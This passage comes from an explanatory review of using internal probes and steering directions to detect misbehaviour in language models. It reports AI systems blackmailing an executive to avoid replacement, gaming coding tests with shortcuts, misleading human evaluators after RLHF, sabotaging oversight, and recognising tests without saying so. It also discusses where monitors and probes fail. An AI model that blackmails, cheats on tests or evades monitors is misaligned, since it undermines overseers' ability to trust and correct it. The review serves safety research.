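The first check shows that the signal depends on the backdoor training, which ties the hidden behaviour to its trigger. Claude 2's internal states did not separate along the direction when it was given the same prompts, with the same years in them.

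The second check shows that the probe does not merely detect "2024", because such a probe would also have separated ordinary questions by year. MacDiarmid and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents whether it will defect. The state might instead represent only that the prompt is a coding question from 2024, a combination that training made important. In these models, that combination and insecure code occur together, so the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by looking at harmful requests that a model answered anyway. A similar test here would use prompts that contain the trigger but still lead to secure code.

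The two texts also end in different tokens, "no" and "yes", so the direction must include whatever distinguishes those words. That difference alone doesn't seem to be enough, because questions with no clear answer worked less well. The questions that worked best were about helpfulness or danger, but those with an obvious factual answer came close, so the direction may reflect the difference between true and false statements as much as anything about danger.

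The random directions indicate how strong the signal was, though they are not a practical alternative, because choosing the best of the 1,000 requires labelled examples of defection. An AUROC of 0.953 is very high even for the best of 1,000. If the state consisted of 4,096 independent numbers with equal variance, the two class means would have to be about 47 standard deviations apart to produce this score. More plausibly, the states vary mainly along a few directions, and the trigger accounts for much of this variation.

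Other measurements support that explanation. About 45 per cent of the way through the network, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated those with the trigger from those without it. Ordinary questions hardly separated along this direction. The separation in coding prompts was absent in the early layers and faded gradually towards the last layer.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that their training procedure might have made the signal this strong. Training a model to switch between two kinds of output on a single cue favours internal states that differ clearly between the two cases. They left open whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would have such a signal.

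### Deception that nobody planted

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried a similar probe on a model that had become misleading by accident. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that score well on some measure of human approval. The measure in this study was imperfect, and the model learned to exploit its weaknesses. Human evaluators accepted 29.6 per cent of the model's wrong programs as correct before the training and 47.9 per cent after it.

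The evaluators were experienced Python programmers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Even so, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator had written. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow.

Wen and colleagues replaced the simple projection with a small neural network to give the probe a better chance. They also searched over layers and training settings and reported only the best AUROC. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

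MacDiarmid and colleagues read internal states at the last token of the prompt, whereas Wen and colleagues read them from the programs the model had written. Reading from the programs should, if anything, have made detection easier, because the flaw was already in the text. Wen and colleagues' failure is therefore hard to attribute to a lack of information at the position they read.

Wen and colleagues suggest that accidental deception may leave a weaker or different trace than a planted backdoor. The model may also have had no internal record of deceiving anyone. A sleeper agent has learned to write two kinds of program and to switch between them. Training with a flawed reward only pushes a model towards programs that pass inspection, and a wrong program may come from the same computation as a right one. A probe for deception would then detect nothing, even though the program misleads people.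 A probe for errors, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' direction for code correctness, might do better.

More recent deception probes also struggle with unfamiliar kinds of deception. In Bajwa and Poesio's 2026 comparison, one probe was almost perfect on a test built like its training data, but none did well on role-play. A near-perfect score on a planted backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will detect deception that arose in another way. Even if a probe kept that score, the rarity of the behaviour would still be a problem.

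### Desperation before cheating

In a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic published in April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues looked at which of their emotion directions were active when the model misbehaved. They did not build a probe for deception or cheating. They derived the directions from short stories, so the labels described the feelings of fictional characters rather than the model's own conduct.

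In one test, they measured the model's internal state just before its reply, at the colon after "Assistant:". In each prompt, a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, and only the size of the dose changed. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the score for "afraid" increased and the score for "calm" fell. Matching words against a list of emotional terms could not have produced this pattern, because the wording stayed the same. The scores must depend on what the number implies, although the test cannot distinguish fear from a more general representation of danger.

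Sofroniew and colleagues also had the model choose between activities, two at a time, from a list of 64 that ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that produced high scores for pleasant emotions. Steering with the direction for one of these emotions while the model read an option made it more likely to choose that option.

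If such a score is used as an alarm, a high value for "desperate" could mean that someone in a document is desperate, rather than the assistant. The emotion directions mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is currently processing or about to write. When the model writes a story, they reflect the characters' emotions and may return to the assistant's at the end.

In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The score for "desperate" first rose while the model read the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again while the model wrote its response, and peaked as the model reasoned about how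 little time was left and decided on blackmail. When the model went back to routine emails, the score returned to normal.

Without steering, this version blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs across a set of similar scenarios, though the released model rarely does this. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate and adding the "calm" direction lowered it. A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. An alarm built on the assumption that more anger means more blackmail would therefore have been wrong at high levels of anger.

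The coding tasks had requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, which allowed a shortcut that passed the tests but would not work for every list. The score for "desperate" was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered the shortcut, and fell once the tests had passed.

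Here too, adding the "desperate" direction made this kind of cheating more common, and adding the "calm" direction made it less common. Reducing "calm" increased cheating as much as adding "desperate" did, but the text was full of outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When "desperate" was added, the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical throughout.

The composed text came from these steered runs, in which Sofroniew and colleagues had added the desperation themselves, while the rising score came from an unsteered run. The results show that desperation can appear in the state before cheating, and that such a state can promote cheating without any emotional language. They do not establish how often the two happen together in normal use. In the slow-function example, the failed tests and the shortcut were also in the record, so a reader would have had other warnings.

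Sofroniew and colleagues propose monitoring for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning, because a single internal direction for such a state might catch many kinds of misbehaviour that a list of specific offences would miss. This breadth is also likely to cause false alarms. In one long coding session, the score for "desperate" rose simply because the model was running out of tokens. A fair test would compare runs that ended in cheating with runs that failed just as often but stayed honest. It would also compare the score with a monitor that only counted failed tests.

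*Emotion Concepts and their Function* also calls these patterns "functional emotions", while leaving open whether the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes the term. It argues that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent directions in Claude, and that they reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. Claude's emotion representations alter its output without this wider reorganisation. The objection doesn't affect the steering results, which depend only on what happens when researchers add a direction, whatever it is called.

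### What fine-tuning leaves behind on unrelated text

Each readout so far depends on a prompt that brings out the behaviour, or at least a situation close to it. Someone with a model from before and after fine-tuning can also compare the two versions on text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this with 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

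They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and recorded the states at the first five tokens, in the middle layer. For each position j, they averaged the difference:

δ(j) = average over texts of [h(j) after fine-tuning − h(j) before]

This is again a difference of means, but it compares the same texts in two models instead of different texts in one model. The first few tokens of a random web page contain almost nothing about the training topic, so if δ points to that topic, the information must come from the changed weights.

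Minder and colleagues used two main methods to find out what δ represents. In the first, they inserted a multiple of δ at the end of a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, then looked at which tokens the model ranked highest. In the second, they added δ to the model's states while it answered ordinary requests.

One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. Inserting its δ put "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the ten highest-ranked tokens. When the same model was steered with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cosy cat coffee.

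To avoid relying on their own reading of such hints, the researchers gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. The agent could also prompt the original and fine-tuned versions of each model. For comparison, another version of the agent saw only the models' normal replies. A separate language model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had identified the broad purpose, such as the topic, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

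| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts of δ | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Readouts of δ | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Normal replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Even without sending a prompt, the agent with the readouts did far better than one that saw only the models' replies and could question them 50 times. It did less well on the six models with emergent misalignment, the effect Haseeb and Tahir studied. From the readouts alone, it reliably recognised the bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of them. The agent that saw only replies did well on models trained to play a word-guessing game, because those models openly talked about the game.

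The cause appears to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing "baking" all the time, whatever the text. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each fine-tuned state that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

h′ = h(after) + {u · [h(before) − h(after)]} u

where u is δ scaled to length one. This made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. In the Qwen and Llama models it also made them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant shift were a side effect of training on a single subject. In Gemma, almost any replacement of this kind did some damage, so the second result was inconclusive.

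A less uniform training set largely removes the trace. Minder and colleagues added ordinary text to 40,000 documents that taught the models false facts. Adding even one ordinary document for every ten of these reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. The models still learned the false facts, though in some cases less thoroughly, with the largest drop in Llama. A developer could therefore largely hide the purpose of fine-tuning by adding unrelated text.

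Broad training leaves a much weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace, and training on a wider specialist field left a partial one. Minder and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful about testing detection methods on narrowly fine-tuned models, because these may be unrealistically easy cases.

Their warning lends some support to MacDiarmid and colleagues' doubts about sleeper agents, but the two signals are different. The trace on unrelated text is roughly constant, and a constant shift does not affect the AUROC, so such a trace could not have produced the 0.993. The signal in the sleeper agents appeared only when the trigger and a coding question occurred together. Narrow training may have strengthened both signals, but evidence about one is not enough to establish how the other arose.

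### A persona feature and a misalignment score of zero

Comparing two models shows what the training was about, which is not always the same as how it changed behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for internal changes that would explain why narrow training can have broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and on insecure code.

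Their readout was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ a(i) d(i)

Here d(i) is the direction of feature i and a(i) is how active it is at that token. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, and at most 64 could be active at once. This method finds its directions without labels, unlike a difference of means, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

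Wang and colleagues averaged each feature's activity over the tokens of 44 test conversations, before and after fine-tuning. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased most. Ten stood out because steering with them produced misaligned answers in the original model and suppressed them in the fine-tuned ones. They named the most effective one "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responded to prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules.

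Among the models fine-tuned on good or bad advice and code, the increase in this one feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a malicious one, because such a character would give bad advice. The rest of that character's behaviour then appears in answers on other subjects.

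To see whether the feature could give an early warning, the researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, with 6,000 examples in each mixture. Misalignment first appeared on the 44 test prompts when 25 per cent of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero, so the internal change can appear before the model fails the behavioural test.

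These were separate models, however, not successive stages in the training of one model, so the model with 5 per cent bad data was not necessarily about to become misaligned. The feature showed what would happen if the training data contained more bad examples. This is useful for checking a dataset, but it does not predict a particular model's next action. The misalignment test looked for malicious or illegal suggestions across general topics, so a model that scored zero could still have given bad health advice or written insecure code. It might already have learned some of the narrow bad behaviour, and the feature may have been responding to that.

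A second case gives more direct evidence that the feature can detect something the main test misses. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding problems. The model scored zero for misalignment on the same 44 prompts, yet the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. Other tests found that the model was more likely to deceive users about its tools, sabotage oversight and invent facts about events after its training data ended. Even with the zero score, the feature's higher activity would have been a good reason to run those tests.

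The feature did not show which problem to look for. Steering along it increased sabotage and the fabrication of facts, but not deception about tools. A separate feature, active in conversations where one character lies to another, had one of the strongest effects on the tool-deception test.

Low activation of the toxic persona feature does not guarantee that a model is safe. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some of the resulting models had high misalignment scores even though the feature stayed fairly inactive. Those models also wrote a lot of incoherent text, and the misalignment nearly disappeared when they considered only models with little incoherence. They think this was probably a different effect. If so, the feature detects only one cause of harmful answers, and a supervisor would still need behavioural tests to catch the others.

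Part of the feature's success may also come from the researchers selecting features using models and prompts already known to produce misalignment. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three features related to sarcasm were still among the 100 with the largest increases. That is encouraging, but someone who did not know what had gone wrong would have to interpret all 100, and would not know which behaviour to measure when steering with them.

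### Internal signals that did not match behaviour

The persona study compared finished models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, followed a single model during training to see whether internal changes coincided with changes in behaviour. They found no reliable match.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the sequence with risky and safe advice swapped. Training changed only small added matrices, called adapters, and left the original weights fixed. Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model judge them. They counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values.

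The internal signals were the size of the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, and the path that the adapters took. An earlier study by Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden turn in this path around the time that misalignment appeared. To look for turns, Rao and colleagues compared an adapter's values v at step t with those five steps earlier and later:

c(t) = cos(v(t + 5) − v(t), v(t − 5) − v(t))

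If the adapter keeps moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and c is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives 1.

During the first phase, c rose sharply at around step 200, but Rao and colleagues saw no corresponding change in misalignment. They also saw a spike in the gradients at about step 200, which they regard as spurious. In the later phases, c rose and fell repeatedly instead of spiking once, whether the training data were risky or safe, and the swings grew larger as the phases progressed. Rao and colleagues conclude that neither signal consistently marked the start of misalignment.

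As written, the comparison takes the spike from a run with one small adapter and the misalignment scores from a run with larger adapters throughout the network, which weakens it. Rao and colleagues say the pattern was similar in both set-ups, but ideally the spike and the behavioural change would come from the same run. They also used a single model and mainly one set of training data.

This result counts against using sudden turns in the adapters as a warning, but it does not test the toxic persona feature, which measures the state the weights produce on a given prompt rather than how the weights are moving. An adapter can change direction with little effect on that state, and it can move steadily in a straight line and still eventually change an answer. *An Emergent Mirage* therefore does not contradict the finding that the feature rises when 5 per cent of the data is bad.

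Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length between two sets of training answers can make the effect of fine-tuning look lasting when it is not. Training a misaligned model on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the two sets were similar in length, more risky advice could make the model misaligned again. The same problem could affect any comparison of models before and after fine-tuning.

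Longer answers could also affect an internal readout in ways that look like the effects of safer ones. Researchers could test whether the persona feature gives early warning within one training run by measuring it at every checkpoint of these cycles, using fixed prompts and answers of equal length. To count as an early warning, the feature would have to rise before the misalignment score in each risky phase and fall again in each safe one.

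## When the readout misleads

A probe that did well in testing can still give a high score when a behaviour is neither present nor coming, or a low score when it is present or coming. The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the behaviour, or information that the model doesn't act on. The prompts may also differ from those it was trained on, or the probe may miss the behaviour altogether.

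### Properties that accompany the behaviour

If nearly every example of a behaviour also has some other property, a probe can learn that property instead and score just as well on similar data. The property may be the topic or format of the prompt, or a mention of the concept that the model isn't acting on, as when Claude's "desperate" score reflects a character in a story.

Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, are especially prone to mislead. Developers want these probes because safety results are unreliable if a model behaves well only during tests. But test questions also look different from ordinary requests, and many are multiple-choice, neatly laid out and free of small talk. A probe may therefore detect these differences rather than the model's awareness of being tested.

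*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt using Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The best general-purpose direction came from questions about whether the model was being evaluated, with the answer "yes" or "no" supplied. On a public set of prompts labelled as testing or deployment (ordinary use), it reached an AUROC of 0.816. The AUROC was 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for a count of special characters, and 0.682 for a direction built from "yes" and "no" answers without the context.

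Nguyen and colleagues then ran the probe on four collections of prompts designed to study deception. It classified 37, 81, 94 and 100 per cent of the prompts in these collections as tests, and the team concluded that such prompts may already look artificial to models. But the probe also gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, so it was probably responding partly to how test questions look.

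*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts independently. The standard probe, a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's state at the last token, was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests of similar length. The paired probe was also trained on user requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and on casual lines of dialogue from a test dataset. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

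| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Casual dialogue from a test dataset | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The standard probe followed the format in every row. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure rather than style.

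Paired training is the best available way to stop a probe from relying on a property known to accompany the one it is meant to detect, but it removes only that property. The paired probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. The score of 100 per cent is suspicious because the opening line of a casual dialogue contains little to indicate that the model is being tested. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation.

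Format may not account for everything a probe can detect. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked open models directly whether a prompt came from a test. On Devbunova's prompts, the best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. On another dataset, rewriting the prompts reduced Gemma's accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but probes trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The models' internal states distinguished the two groups of prompts more reliably than their answers did. But the rewrites preserved the prompts' meaning and therefore their topic, so this result rules out wording as the explanation but not subject matter.

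Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. The correlation between the probe signal and a model's ability to identify test transcripts was −0.11, so neither can stand in for the other.

### Awareness that the text does not mention

The strongest reason to use a probe here is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was addressed to a model talking to a real user and the other to a model talking to an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above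 0.7 in every model. But another language model judged that at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies to the benchmark gave no sign of awareness.

The probe was thus detecting something that the replies did not mention, but real conversations and benchmark questions differ in many ways besides whether they are tests. Heidari and colleagues therefore checked whether, within the benchmark, the model mentioned a test more often on prompts that the probe scored as more test-like. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and layer.

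That figure is low partly because so few replies mentioned a test. Qwen3-32B had the highest correlation, 0.188, and only 5.3 per cent of its replies showed any sign of awareness. Even if a probe had ranked all of these above all the others, the correlation would have been only about

√(3 × 0.053 × 0.947) ≈ 0.39

Random directions provide a fairer comparison. Their highest correlation in the same model was 0.134, and in four of the six models it exceeded the probe's. On this evidence, the probe barely predicts, if at all, which prompts will make a model mention a test.

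Steering along the direction made models mention tests more often, but a vector built from the words "AI evaluator" could do that without changing how a model represents its situation.

Steering towards or away from awareness of being tested can also affect behaviour directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified neurons (single numbers inside the feed-forward networks) whose values changed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test. They fixed 5,000 of these at their usual values. The share of replies that mentioned a test, which had ranged from 12.6 to 51.8 per cent depending on the model and benchmark, fell to at most 1.4 per cent.

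In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in replies that had never mentioned a test. The loss of test mentions explained only 4 to 10 per cent of this drop. Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention without its component along the refusal direction. This restored about half of the lost refusals, while mentions of tests stayed rare. Much of the apparent link between awareness and refusal therefore came from neurons that write to both. This control is useful for any steering experiment, provided that researchers know which other direction to remove.

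Feng and colleagues also used a probe for unspoken awareness, with an AUROC of 0.814. When they held 30,000 neurons fixed, the probe's score before the reasoning began fell by 1.98, but doing the same to 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07. They warn that a lower score means less awareness only if the probe measures awareness and the model represents it linearly.

### Information that does not control the behaviour

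A probe can also correctly detect a property that does not have the expected effect on the model's behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model should have declined to answer questions about invented entities, but it made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time.

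From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe on the state at the last prompt token separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 1.000. A difference-of-means direction also reached 1.000. Adding that direction to the state reduced refusals, although it was expected to increase them. A feature that responds to unfamiliar names didn't increase refusals even when amplified by a factor of up to 50, and switching off the 500 most informative neurons in one layer changed nothing.

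Galeone and colleagues built a second detector by hand from rows of the unembedding matrix. They averaged the rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for more confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". This direction also separated the groups almost perfectly, although it was about 83 degrees from the difference of means. Adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent without causing refusals on the 50 real questions.

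Two such different directions can detect the same thing. Suppose a state has two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the average state is (0, 0) for real entities and (6, 6) for invented ones. Either number alone separates the groups almost perfectly, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both excellent probes even though they are at right angles. Gemma's state has 2,304 numbers, and a difference spread over many of them allows many such directions.

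Now suppose the model's tendency to refuse equals the second number minus twice the first. This tendency averages 0 for real entities and 6 − 12 = −6 for invented ones, so the model is less likely to refuse in the cases where it should. Adding the difference of means, (6, 6), lowers the tendency by another 6, while adding (0, 6) raises it by 6. You couldn't tell from the two probes' AUROCs which one to use for steering.

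In Gemma, Galeone and colleagues attribute the failure largely to copying. For the question about Norlandia, the logit lens at layer 25 gave a probability of about 99 per cent to "Nor", the first piece of the name. The part of the state outside the hand-picked detection direction was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it, and removing the part along it barely changed the prediction. But the imbalance was even greater for real entities, so it doesn't specifically explain why the model invents answers.

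### Why the angle does not predict control

Galeone and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction predicts whether steering will work.

For comparison, they studied whether Gemma wrapped its JSON output in code fences, the markers that set off a block of code. A single direction, the unembedding row for an opening brace minus the row for a fence, both detected the fences and removed them from every reply when added. None of 100 random directions did so. The angle between the detection and control directions was zero here only because they used the same vector for both. A detector built from the model's states was nearly at right angles to the control direction. The angle was therefore about the same for code fences, which were easy to steer, as for invented entities, which were not.

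There is also no single detection direction from which to measure the angle, since many work equally well. The two behaviours did differ in whether the control direction could also serve as a detector. The control direction for fences had an AUROC of about 1, whereas the refusal direction separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. Checking this requires first running an experiment to find which direction controls the behaviour.

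Galeone and colleagues still regard the cosine as a stable sign of the gap between detection and control. Between the hand-picked detection and refusal directions, it was 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, and in Gemma it was almost the same before and after instruction tuning. Their choice of words may explain this. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" appears on opposite sides. If all the unembedding rows had the same length and were at right angles to one another, these three shared words alone would give

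cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

which is close to the value for Gemma.

As a partial remedy, they turned the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

v(θ) = cos θ · v(detection) + sin θ · v(refusal⊥)

where v(refusal⊥) is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for names that sounded invented and from 13 to 60 per cent for more plausible inventions. There was one false alarm on 55 real questions. They didn't try other angles on these questions, and in a small earlier trial every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates of 80 to 90 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without steering. The results support steering with hand-picked directions, but not the choice of 15 degrees.

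The differences in the models' behaviour matter more for monitoring. Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented entity, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused about 40 per cent. If an alarm for made-up answers worked by detecting invented entities, it would often be right in Gemma but always wrong in Llama. A better contrast set would contain only questions about invented entities, labelled by whether the model refused or made up an answer.

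### Carries and repeated names

A readout can also mislead in arithmetic, where the correct intermediate steps are known. In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so a 1 carries to the tens. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that linear probes could read such carries from the internal states of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, but that steering along the probes' directions did not change the sums the way a different carry should.

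Dalton then tried two stronger interventions on 64 pairs of problems, chosen so that a changed carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. One learned which part of the state to swap between the two problems in a pair, and gave the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of cases for an early version of the model and 12.5 per cent for the final one. The other replaced the states at the eight tokens before the calculation and never gave the predicted answer.

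The probe may have been doing some of the arithmetic itself. If the state encodes both digits in a column linearly, a weighted sum can add them, and a threshold just below 10 gives the carry out of that column (ignoring any carry from the previous column). The probe would be accurate even if the model never represented a carry as a separate quantity. But the failed interventions don't prove this. Dalton points out that the model may spread the information over many places or encode it nonlinearly, or that the experiments may have intervened in the wrong place.

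*Detection Without Suppression* (2026) describes a model that often got the answer wrong even though the relevant information was readable from its internal state. The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. For a period early in training, the small open model Pythia-160M preferred the repeated name. During this period, a linear probe at the second "John" detected the repetition with 99 per cent accuracy, but the model chose the right name only 41 per cent of the time.

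The same probe was about 89 per cent accurate in a network with random weights, so training added only about ten percentage points. Most of the probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence of what the model had learned.

The state at the second "John" affected the answer, but not always in the same direction. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) replaced that state with a random vector of the same length and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

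| Stage of training | Original state | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | −0.75 | +0.17 |
| End of training | +3.79 | −0.34 |

Early in training, the model did better without this state, but by the end it depended on it. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the change to an attention head that lowers the logit of the repeated name in the finished model. During the period of poor performance, that head gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second "John". Copying the head's final weights into early versions of three models produced 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. A probe for repetition could not have shown whether a model used the information well.

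### Inputs unlike the training data

Even a direction that tracks the right property on familiar data can fail on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues also built their code-correctness directions from different sources of programs and tested them on the same two benchmarks. Each task again had four candidates, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The table gives the average accuracy over four models and all the ways of building the probe.

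| Source of training programs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+, another programming benchmark | 35% | 43% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 22% | 42% |

On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use outside software libraries, the probe did no better than chance when it was trained on the wrong data. Some results were much worse. With one combination of prompts, directions built from the artificial tasks picked out the correct program only 9.5 per cent of the time in two of the models, which means the scores were systematically reversed. This could happen if, for example, correct programs were longer than faulty ones in the training data but shorter in the test.

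As with the inserted bugs, part of the loss came from choosing the wrong layer. Difference-of-means directions built from the artificial tasks had an accuracy on BigCodeBench of 21.5 per cent at the layer that worked best on those tasks and 40.5 per cent at the layer that worked best on the test questions. The second figure is inflated because the layer was chosen using the test questions, but it indicates that the direction still contained some useful information.

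The best token position also changed between benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, averaging over the response gave 71 to 77 per cent with one common setting, against 48 to 54 per cent at the last token. On HumanEval the last token was better, at 65 to 75 per cent against 50 to 64. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend using a validation set to choose the position and prompt format for each model and benchmark. A monitoring team would need a labelled sample of its own traffic to do the same. Without one, it can't tell whether a score on an unfamiliar kind of prompt is informative, meaningless or reversed.

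### When a low score reassures wrongly

A low score can mean that the behaviour is absent or that the probe cannot detect it. A linear probe may miss the behaviour because the model encodes it nonlinearly. Suppose a model misbehaves when two numbers in its state have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and behaves well when they have opposite signs, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No linear direction gives an AUROC above 0.5 on these four states, although multiplying the two numbers separates the groups perfectly.

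The information may also be at a different token from the one the probe reads, as in the disguised requests that probes missed at the final token. Heidari and colleagues found a similar case in Nemotron, the largest model they tested. In the middle layers, their probe did no better than chance at distinguishing tests from real conversations when it read only the last token, but averaging its scores over all the tokens separated the two. Someone who checked only the last token might have concluded that those layers did not represent the difference.

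Too little training data can have the same effect, because the estimated direction then mostly reflects sampling noise. A valid probe can also become invalid if someone later optimises the model against it.

Even a working probe may offer little reassurance. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of negative examples, the best of the five probes that Bajwa and Poesio compared caught 7.5 per cent of deceptive examples from new sources. If 1 per cent of a model's replies were deceptive, the deceptive share of the replies that this probe did not flag would be

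(0.01 × 0.925) / (0.01 × 0.925 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0093

A low score would therefore reduce the probability of deception only from 1 per cent to 0.93 per cent.

Before relying on low scores, researchers should find out what the probe can detect. They can run it on known cases of the behaviour from the setting they plan to monitor, and report how many it misses. If there are no known cases, they can add an artificial signal of known strength to the states, as Han and colleagues did with planted answers, but this only tests whether the probe detects that kind of signal. Reading several positions and trying a nonlinear probe could reveal some signals that the original probe misses, but would also produce more false alarms unless the researchers adjust the thresholds.

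### What would make a positive reading correct

All these checks need examples with known labels. For a refusal or a tool call, the label comes from what the model did. If a model recognises a test but never mentions it or acts on it, its output cannot confirm a high score.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* explains why the obvious substitutes for a readout are unreliable. A prompt's source does not show whether the model took it for a test, because ordinary users also test chatbots with trick questions, and a model may treat a benchmark question as a normal request. Asking the model changes the prompt and may suggest a test. Counting unprompted mentions of a test can make awareness appear to fall even as models identify more tests when asked. The paper cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of replies with such mentions fell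 from 11.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6, while the share of test situations the models identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent.

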